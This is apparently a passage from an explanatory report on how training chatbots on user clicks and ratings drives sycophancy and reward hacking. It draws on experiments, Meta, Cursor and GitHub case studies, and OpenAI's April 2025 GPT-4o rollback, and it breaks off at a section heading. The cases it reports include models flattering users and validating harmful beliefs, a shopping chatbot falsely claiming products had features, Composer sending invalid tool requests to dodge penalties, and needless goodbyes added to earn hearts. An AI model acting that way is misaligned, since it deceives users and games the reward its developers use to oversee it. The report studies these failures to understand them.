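Evidence that people reward agreement goes back at least to 2023, when Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues analyzed human preference data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. One of their main findings, cited by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), was that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

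Studies that vary how much a chatbot agrees with users give firmer evidence. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two such experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum whose members had blamed the person asking. They then read an AI reply that sided with either that person or the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either reasonable or unreasonable.

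The table shows how much higher or lower the sycophantic group scored than the other group, on scales of about seven points.

| | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.61 |
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |

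People rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in both experiments, even though these answers left them more sure of themselves and less willing to apologize. Personality, demographics and attitudes to AI did not detectably affect this preference.

The second experiment probably overstates how much people prefer flattery. Its non-sycophantic chatbot had instructions to treat the participant's behavior as "morally unacceptable", so the experiment compared a chatbot that supported participants with one that accused them. Nobody outside the conversation had judged who was at fault, so some participants may have had good reason to rate the accusing chatbot lower. The first experiment is stronger on this point because forum users had already judged who was at fault, but its participants only imagined themselves in the dispute.

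Cheng and colleagues (2026) later published an extended version in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They also report that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, so many users already receive such answers.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to be polite but to put accuracy before agreement, and to change its position only if the user offered a good reason. Two others were told to be mildly and strongly sycophantic, and a baseline version had no special instructions. All four were about equally accurate on neutral questions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version.

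Naveed and Fain then had 200 people talk with one of the four versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the objective version and 4.41 for the baseline. Participants also found the objective version less respectful and less trustworthy than the baseline. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the baseline.

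This suggests that people penalize pushback more than they reward extra flattery. If their clicks followed the same pattern, training would push a candid chatbot toward the usual level of agreement more strongly than it would push a chatbot beyond that level. The experiment does not show that people prefer falsehoods, because the policy questions had no correct answers and the accuracy figures came from a separate test. The instructions also changed the chatbot's tone, so participants may have disliked how it disagreed. A pleasing assistant does not always do measurable harm, either. In a second study, where 198 people used the four versions to improve emails, an AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final drafts.

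A click also doesn't show why someone liked an answer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked one to continue with. They picked the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

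### Whether users notice flattery

If users recognized sycophancy and disliked it, their clicks would discourage it. They can recognize it when asked to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots about 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones.

People often don't notice sycophancy when nobody prompts them to look for it. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues called the sycophantic AI "objective" and "fair" about as often as the non-sycophantic one. This matters for clicks because thumbs buttons don't prompt users to consider whether an answer was flattering.

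On the same sycophancy scale, obsequiousness correlated with lower trust (−0.26 and −0.34), excitement correlated with higher trust (0.24 and 0.25), and uncritical agreement was almost unrelated to trust. Training on users' approval might therefore remove the obsequiousness and leave the uncritical agreement, which would make the remaining sycophancy harder to spot.

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied how users discover sycophancy. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written in the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users noticed stock phrases of praise. Others tested for sycophancy by submitting ideas they knew to be bad, posing as a different person, or putting the same question to several chatbots. A few found that ChatGPT reversed its position when they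 reworded a question.

Most of these tests require more than one answer, so a user who clicks immediately has not run them. The posts cannot show how many users notice sycophancy, because Noshin and colleagues searched for posts about it, and people who don't notice it have little reason to post. The researchers also found that some users wanted affirmation, particularly people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation. For these users, a thumbs up may accurately indicate that the answer helped, at least in the moment.

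### How training amplifies a small preference

The example of opening compliments showed that training can turn a modest advantage in clicks into a habit. Shapira and colleagues work out when this happens with sycophancy. Their analysis starts from a given reward, however it was learned, so it applies to a reward model trained on clicks as well as one trained on annotators' comparisons.

Consider a prompt $x$ in which the user expresses a false belief. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ endorses the belief and 0 if it does not. As shown earlier, the best new policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $w(x,y)=\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then divides by $Z(x)$, which is the average of $w$ over the reference model's answers. The share of sycophantic answers under the new policy is therefore

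$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g\,w]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w]}$$

Subtracting the old share gives the theorem:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(g,w)}{Z(x)}$$

The covariance, $\mathbb{E}[gw]-\mathbb{E}[g]\,\mathbb{E}[w]$, is positive when sycophantic answers tend to have larger weights than the others. If $p$ is the share of sycophantic answers under the reference model, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of the sycophantic answers and the rest, the change equals

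$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

Sycophancy thus grows exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Because the weights are exponential, a few very highly rewarded answers can determine which is larger. If the reference model never endorses the false belief, $p$ is zero and training has no sycophantic answers to amplify.

Training on clicks can go wrong even when users like corrections better on average, as an invented example shows. Suppose the reference model endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the other 80%. For corrections, 55% of clicks are thumbs up. Half of the answers that endorse the belief are warm and get 73%, while the other half grovel and get 27%, for an average of 50%. Taking the logarithm of the odds of a thumbs up gives rewards of about 0.2 for corrections, 1 for warm agreement and −1 for groveling.

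With $\beta=1$, the average weights are $m_1=(e^{1}+e^{-1})/2\approx1.54$ and $m_0=e^{0.2}\approx1.22$, and $Z$ is about 1.29. The sycophantic share therefore rises by $0.2\times0.8\times(1.54-1.22)/1.29$, or about 4 percentage points. Other values of $\beta$ give very different results:

| $\beta$ | Sycophantic answers after training |
|---|---|
| 10 | 19.8% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% |

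When the penalty for moving away from the reference model is high, the average reward determines whether sycophancy rises or falls, and in this case it falls slightly. As the penalty shrinks, the highest rewards have more influence. Warmly agreeing responses earn those rewards here, so the model eventually produces almost nothing else.

Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the best-scoring answer from larger sets made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest. Training on human feedback can therefore increase sycophancy on some questions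 while reducing it on others.

They also prove that a penalty can cancel the growth while changing the trained model as little as possible. The developer subtracts $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$, about 0.23 in the invented case with $\beta=1$, from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. In practice, the developer must know which beliefs are false and have a reliable way to detect agreement with them. A chatbot may also learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

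Lambert leaves open whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, as users who click normally do. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes sycophancy worse, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to favor answers that agree with it, while an annotator who reads the same prompt may not hold that belief. If agreement also makes satisfied users more likely to click, the reward for agreement rises further, as it did for the warm sign-off.

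### Where sycophancy comes from

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue that people's preferences are not mainly to blame for sycophancy. They traced it through the training of three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy of each after every major stage: pre-training on text, supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, and preference training. Yang and colleagues tested whether each copy abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions, and validated users who asked for personal advice.

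Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. After fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. On the advice test, for example, Tülu 3 scored 47.5% after pre-training, 74.5% after fine-tuning and 73.7% after preference training. Fine-tuning also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training, and the most sycophantic datasets were all fine-tuning datasets.

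These results suggest that ending preference training would not be enough to make chatbots candid. Human preferences may still have contributed to some of the sycophancy indirectly, because larger models that had gone through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data. By one internal measure, the preferred answers in the preference data were also more sycophantic than the rejected ones for all three models.

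In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined the preferences themselves. They point out that agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong, so they had an AI grader judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. On a set of test cases, the grader matched the majority human verdict 92% of the time.

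They compared three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena contains votes from the public on a website for comparing chatbots. Community Alignment contains the choices of annotators in five countries, from a project designed to capture diverse values. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

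| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement was weak overall, and in most pairs from two of the datasets, both answers agreed with the user equally. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators do not simply like flattery, but they note that a model could still learn from the appropriate cases that agreement is generally rewarded. They did not test this, because they audited the labels without training a model on them.

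The two studies are compatible. One found that people's choices weakly favored agreement, and the other found that training on preferences usually changed sycophancy little. Some sycophancy also arises after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of about 7 percentage points.

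Neither study settles what effect clicks would have. Yang and colleagues tested ready-made sets of paired answers, not reactions from the models' own users. Of the three datasets in the other study, Chatbot Arena is closest to thumbs clicks because its voters are members of the public following no employer's guidelines. It also shows by far the strongest preference for agreement when the user is morally in the wrong, which fits the conjecture about people who judge answers to their own prompts. But the datasets also differ in their questions and models, and Arena voters compare two answers side by side, whereas a thumbs click rates one. The annotator findings are therefore weak reassurance about clicks, especially on personal conflicts.

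A company that trains an existing chatbot on users' clicks needs to know whether this will make the chatbot more sycophantic, regardless of where its sycophancy began. Even a chatbot that is already fairly sycophantic can become more so, as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 showed.

### Asking again once the outcome is known

If users rate answers before they know how those answers turned out, the developer can ask for ratings later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which the person rating an answer first sees a simulated outcome.

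The main test was set in an imaginary store. A shopper needed a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see the specifications of the three products on offer. A larger language model played the shopper, talked to the chatbot, decided what to buy and compared the service with that in another conversation. In ordinary training, it judged the service immediately. In the hindsight version, it first simulated what happened next, such as the shopper discovering that the television lacked 8K.

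The delay removes an incentive to mislead. A chatbot can improve an immediate rating by raising the shopper's expectations, whether or not the product meets them. It cannot change the simulated outcome this way, since that depends on what the shopper bought and not on how the chatbot described it. Liang and colleagues argue that this is why even an imperfect simulator helps.

A simple score measured the real benefit to the shopper. Buying nothing earned 0, and buying a product without the required feature earned −1. A suitable purchase earned the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose while the benefit fell below zero, so shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. In one case where no television had 8K resolution, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did. The one trained with hindsight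 said that none did, an honest but unwelcome answer of the kind that immediate ratings can discourage.

Liang and colleagues then gave both chatbots to 200 real people. Participants decided whether to buy a product, then rated the service. Those who had bought one learned whether it met their needs. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
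|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants' first ratings of the two chatbots were almost identical, although one chatbot helped people and the other left them worse off on average. If these participants had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the end of the conversation, the developer would have had little sign that anything was wrong. The experiment does not show how often this happens in real products, because a language model supplied the ratings used in training and the store made deception unusually easy to reward.

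Hindsight was also unusually easy to simulate in the store because the simulator had access to a complete table of specifications. Nothing similar exists for a career decision or a family quarrel. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes that unfold over many steps would need more elaborate simulation.

A company could instead ask its real users again after a week or a month. This takes more work than collecting a click, because the company has to keep track of the conversation and contact the user, and many people will not reply. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue for a chatbot mode trained to serve people's long-term well-being, and they describe the further difficulty of working out whether the chatbot caused a later outcome. If someone's relationship improves a month after a conversation, the chatbot's advice is only one possible cause. Feedback also becomes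 sparser and noisier as the delay grows, and training tends to follow whatever signal is plentiful. The company may also have replaced the model by the time the user rates it.

Users never discover some of a chatbot's mistakes. A man who follows its advice not to apologize may never learn that his sister would have forgiven him, and someone who believes its false claim about history may never run into trouble because of it. These users would give the same thumbs up if asked later, so the developer still needs judgments from people who can check the answer or who have no stake in it.

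## What changes when clicks get more weight in training

Developers who train on clicks usually combine them with other rewards, such as annotators' judgments of helpfulness and safety, and must decide how much weight to give each. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of the Meta AI chatbot that differed only in how much weight they gave to users' heart reactions, and Meta tested them on the public. As the weight rose, people left more hearts, but the answers became less helpful and the chatbot began to say goodbye for no reason.

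### Why Meta chose the heart

Meta AI users can press and hold a message to leave a "Love" reaction, shown as a heart. Han and colleagues compared hearts and thumbs by checking which new users were still active in the second week. Users whose ratio of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase in thumbs up went with 5% higher odds, and the same increase in thumbs down went with 7% lower odds. These correlations cannot show that earning more hearts makes people stay, because someone who already enjoys a chatbot is likely both to leave hearts and to come back.

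The researchers then trained a reward model on a million examples. Each contained an answer, up to ten turns of the conversation before it, and a label for whether the answer had received a heart. An answer without a heart got a negative label even if the user had liked it, so the model's score reflects both how much users like an answer and how readily they react.

A random sample of one million examples would have included only about 1,000 hearts, a rate of 0.1%. Han and colleagues raised the share to 10%, or 100,000 examples. This multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111 for every kind of answer, so it should not change which answers score highest.

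They also checked whether a reward model can learn from labels on single answers. They kept one answer from each pair in a public set of comparisons and marked it good or bad. The resulting model was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. As in the KTO tests, though, the labels came from people who had compared two answers. The result suggests that having only a good-or-bad label on one answer is a smaller problem than knowing what a user's click means.

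### Results for the three versions

The training also used two other reward models, one that predicted which answers annotators would find more helpful and one that penalized unsafe answers. The chatbot, a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one that scored highest, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. All three versions gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

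| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between such scores are meaningful. Under the logistic formula, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%. The average loss was therefore modest, though it may have been larger on some kinds of questions.

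The 28% increase in hearts is also small in absolute terms, at 280 more per million answers. Well over 99% of answers still got none. Training changed the chatbot's tone for everyone, but hearts don't measure whether the majority of users, who gave none, liked the change.

The answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their average length changed by no more than 2%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Han and colleagues conclude that training on hearts mainly affected the chatbot's personality.

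The moderate version's gain is less certain than it looks. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, but the significance test treated each of a million prompts per version as an independent trial. One user can leave many hearts, so a million prompts from fewer users provide less information than a million from separate people. The moderate version's p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions were equal, was 0.034. If repeated use by the same people made the variance 17% larger, the p-value would rise above the usual threshold of 0.05. The aggressive version's gain would remain significant even if the variance were almost nine times as large.

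A test of ads at Meta avoided this problem. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to write ads that more people would click on. They randomly assigned 34,849 advertisers to this model or an older one and compared the results by advertiser, so repeated clicks on one advertiser's ads did not count as independent evidence. The new model raised the click rate by 6.7% (p = 0.03).

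### What the reward model could predict

Han and colleagues used the reward model for hearts to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts, then compared the scores with the change in hearts when real users tried each version. The correlation was 0.95, so the scores are useful for comparing versions before release. But the developers had not trained any of these versions to earn hearts, and such training can lead a chatbot to give answers that the reward model overrates.

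In this case, the predictions still got the direction of change right after training. The average predicted score rose by about 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The aggressive version was also the most prone to unwanted goodbyes, a fault that the predicted scores did not reveal.

The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, although users left hearts on answers they thought were correct. It also gave low scores to some correct refusals, because people rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Han and colleagues tried to remove misleading examples with a small safety classifier, but this hardly helped. They kept the data and relied on the safety reward to protect correct refusals. The rate of unsafe answers still rose by more than a percentage point in both versions trained on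 hearts.

### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

The needless goodbyes are a case of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve its purpose. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The heart may have been for help given several turns earlier, but it was attached to the farewell. The reward model therefore learned to score farewells highly, and training made them more common in conversations that were not ending.

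In one example, a user said hello, and the chatbot replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish, and the aggressive version said goodbye turn after turn. Han and colleagues saw this repetition only in the aggressive version, mostly when the user's request was unclear.

Both versions trained on hearts also ended their answers with about half as many questions as the baseline did. When a user said they were having a bad day, the baseline ended by asking what was on their mind. An answer predicted to be more likely to get a heart instead offered encouragement and a list of resources. Training scored each answer separately, so it did not penalize an answer for ending a conversation that might have helped the user more if it had continued.

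The goodbyes account for little of the increase in hearts. Even if messages with "bye" received hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the total by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase probably came from broader changes such as the warmer tone. Developers can easily count goodbyes, but it is harder to tell whether a warmer tone made the answers better.

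Another team at Meta found a similar pattern with thumbs. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users tended to press thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and wishes for a good night are common. They tended to ignore clarifying questions and click once they got a concrete answer, so the model that predicted thumbs up gave higher scores to wordy answers than to questions.

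The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict reactions by recognizing the type of conversation instead of judging the response. It also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns.

Nie and colleagues concluded that predicted clicks were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Instead, they used the predictions as an extra score for ranking several candidate answers, and trained the next version of the chatbot to imitate the top-ranked ones. This gives the chatbot less opportunity to find unusual answers that the reward model overrates, although the ranking can still favor a flawed answer.

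### How different signals produce different faults

Training on hearts reduced questions because people tend to leave hearts on final messages. Signals that depend on the user's next message can instead increase questions. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2024) studied several such signals using 3.1 million messages that Meta's BlenderBot sent to the public between August 2022 and January 2023.

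For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict whether a message would get the desired response, such as a long reply or a joyful one. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate messages, and the classifier picked the one with the highest score. Crowdworkers compared the picked messages with the original chatbot's messages, and GPT-3.5 checked them for particular behaviors. The table gives the results for three signals. The second column shows how often crowdworkers preferred the picked message minus how often they preferred the original.

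| Signal | Preference over original | Asks for information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | – | 32.5% | 17% | 9% |
| User replies at all | −1 point | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply of at least 20 words | +12 points | 46% | 17% | 12.5% |
| Joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 49% | 8.5% | 6% |

Choosing messages that would get any reply made the chatbot more controversial and unfriendly without making people prefer it. Pang and colleagues suggest that provoking people may be a way to keep them talking. Choosing messages that would get a joyful reply halved the share of controversial messages, but Pang and colleagues warn that this might discourage serious discussion, such as about injustice or a bad day. Crowdworkers liked the chatbot's messages best when they were chosen to get a long reply, but this still made unfriendly messages more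 common.

Programming assistants collect another kind of click when a programmer accepts suggested code. GitHub originally trained its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company realized this could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions. A suggestion that finishes one word is easy to accept but saves little work. GitHub therefore began to count how many accepted characters programmers kept in their code. A new model increased that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

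Even after the measure changed, an early version of the new model learned to write longer suggestions padded with comments, the notes that explain code to human readers. GitHub responded by penalizing unnecessary comments.

The company Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that in an A/B test, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The gains are modest, but they suggest that live feedback can improve a product when users can see whether its work succeeds.

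Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. To read files or run commands, it has to send a correctly formatted request to another program. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid requests, so Composer learned to send invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward penalized bad code but not unwritten code. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

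Training on hearts made Meta's chatbot ask too few questions, while Cursor's reward made Composer ask too many. In both cases, the reward misvalued questions whose benefit would come later. Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for such hacks to succeed when real users are trying to get work done. Their argument is more convincing for code, because bad code soon fails, than for flattery or false reassurance, which users often don't notice.

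### How Facebook weighted emotional reactions

Facebook faced a similar decision when it used reactions to choose which posts to show people. In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post article based on internal documents, Merrill and Oremus (2021) report that from 2017 the company counted each emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry") as five likes. Facebook wanted people to post and talk more, and it took an emoji as a sign of stronger feeling than a like because choosing one required an extra step.

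A staff member warned that favoring controversial posts might also promote spam and clickbait. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on posts containing misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. "Wow" and "haha" reactions were also more common on toxic posts and misinformation. Employees proposed different weights for different reactions, but the company dropped a worldwide change at the last minute, which one employee later attributed to caution.

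Facebook reduced the weight of each reaction to four likes in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it set the weight of "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes. Company data scientists found that people then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. Merrill and Oremus do not describe how the data scientists measured this. Facebook also changed other weights at that time, so the change to "angry" may not account for all of the improvement.

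Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the article's headline suggests Facebook singled out anger, when all five reactions had the same higher weight. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" had far more influence on the feed overall.

Both objections are right about Facebook's formula, but neither refutes the finding about bad posts. Under the original weights, a post with 100 likes and 100 angry reactions would earn 600 points from them, as many as a post with 600 likes. A reaction that is rare overall can still greatly promote the posts that attract it, so giving every emotion the same weight affected some kinds of posts more than others.

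Facebook also treated an angry reaction as a reason to show people more of something, although many users may have meant the opposite. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, encouraged users to click it when they disliked a post. A similar error can occur in chatbot training if a user puts a heart on a farewell to mean "thanks, I'm done" and the training process treats it as a request for more farewells.

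### Choosing weights and setting limits

The simplest remedy is to give clicks less weight. Han and colleagues recommend comparing several weights, and they judged the moderate version to be a healthy balance. Yet its responses included "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline's and contained only half as many follow-up questions. The smaller weight prevented the most obvious hacking but left milder forms of the same behavior.

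The best weight is also hard to guess in advance. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained coding agents to imitate logged sessions in which annotators had marked the agent's responses as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers varied how much the negative responses counted in training. The table shows the average score on three programming tests.

| Weight on negative parts | Average score |
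|---|---|
| 1 (same as neutral parts) | 41.8% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0 | 37.2% |

Training the model to imitate responses that drew negative feedback slightly less helped, but larger reductions did harm. The Qwen researchers think this harm occurred because even those responses contain material worth learning from. Some of the unevenness may also be due to chance, since training runs vary. A form of KTO, which pushes the model away from negative responses instead of just having it imitate them less, worked better. On one test, the model trained this way solved 59.8% of tasks, compared with 54.2% for plain imitation.

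Another remedy is to reward hearts only when an answer's helpfulness score reaches a set minimum. Han and colleagues propose this but left it for future work. An invented example shows how such a minimum differs from a weighted sum. Suppose a user says hello, and training favors whichever of three replies has the highest total score, with helpfulness weighted at 0.7.

| Reply | Helpfulness score | Heart score | Total with heart weight 0.1 | Total with heart weight 0.3 |
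|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain offer of help | 1.5 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Warm greeting and offer of help | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| Warm goodbye | 0.5 | 3 | 0.65 | 1.25 |

The low weight selects the plain offer, and the high weight selects the goodbye. A weight of 0.2 would select the warm greeting, but a different prompt might need a different weight. Requiring a helpfulness score of at least 1 and then picking the reply with the highest heart score also selects the warm greeting. A farewell should pass this test when the user really is leaving, because it should then score well on helpfulness.

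In reinforcement learning, the minimum changes the formula for the best new policy. Let $r_H$ be the helpfulness score, $r_L$ the heart score and $h$ the minimum. The other symbols mean what they did before. If some answers pass the minimum, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y|x)\propto\begin{cases}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r_L(x,y)/\beta\big) & \text{if } r_H(x,y)\ge h\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

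If the reward is a weighted sum of helpfulness and heart scores, a high enough heart score can make up for any lack of helpfulness. A minimum helpfulness score prevents this by giving any answer below it zero probability, however many hearts the answer might earn. But helpfulness doesn't count above the minimum, so a barely acceptable answer can beat an excellent one. The developer can reduce this problem by also keeping helpfulness in the reward.

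The minimum also depends on an accurate helpfulness model. If that model gave the needless goodbye a score of 1.1, the goodbye would pass the minimum and then win on hearts. In Meta's experiment, each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts, so using a minimum would require running the helpfulness model on the answers that compete for hearts.

A company can apply the same idea to a whole product. JetBrains (2025), which makes programming tools, wanted its code assistant to show only suggestions that programmers would use. An assistant could raise its acceptance rate by showing only the few suggestions that were almost certain to be right, so JetBrains also required that the share of code completed by the assistant not fall.

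Nie and colleagues limit how far training can raise the reward. They measure how often a reward model scores a new version's answers higher than the previous version's. For version 12, this figure reached 70.7% on conversations from users but only 43.7% on internal conversations. After release, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%, and the model had begun to overuse emojis. The team now aims for about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. The reward came mainly from annotators' comparisons, so this problem is not unique to clicks. The team based the limit on a few releases and judged success by engagement, which is not the same as benefit to users.

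Better data could address the cause of some faults. Jiang and colleagues compared ads that differed only in their text, so a difference in clicks could not come from the image or the target audience. Comparing ads this way worked better than predicting each ad's click rate separately. They still had to penalize length because the model tended to write ads that were too long.

Chatbot developers would find this method hard to copy. Thousands of people may see the same ad, while usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer. If a developer gave two users different answers to the same prompt, and each answer had a 0.1% chance of getting a heart, exactly one would get a heart in only about 0.2% of pairs. The developer could group similar prompts to get more data, but the comparisons would then be less exact.

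Removing a bias from the reward model may not remove it from the chatbot. Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from the text their reward model scored, so emojis could not affect the reward. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so the team had to clean those messages too.

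## Using the same clicks to train and to approve a model: ChatGPT in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs ratings to the model's training, and then approved the model largely because users' clicks in an A/B test were favorable.

### Five days in April

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI explained the episode first in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29, and more fully in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. According to the second account, the release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, and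 on Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Free users got the old version back first, and The Decoder (2025) reported on April 29 that paying users would follow later that day.

Some of the flattery was merely silly. One user jokingly pitched a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Says It’s Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant* that another user described saving a toaster instead of three cows and two cats, and ChatGPT answered that this was not wrong, "just revealing".

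Other replies could have done harm. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects reports from users. One user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". Such posts show what the model could produce, but not how often. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

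### OpenAI's account of the cause

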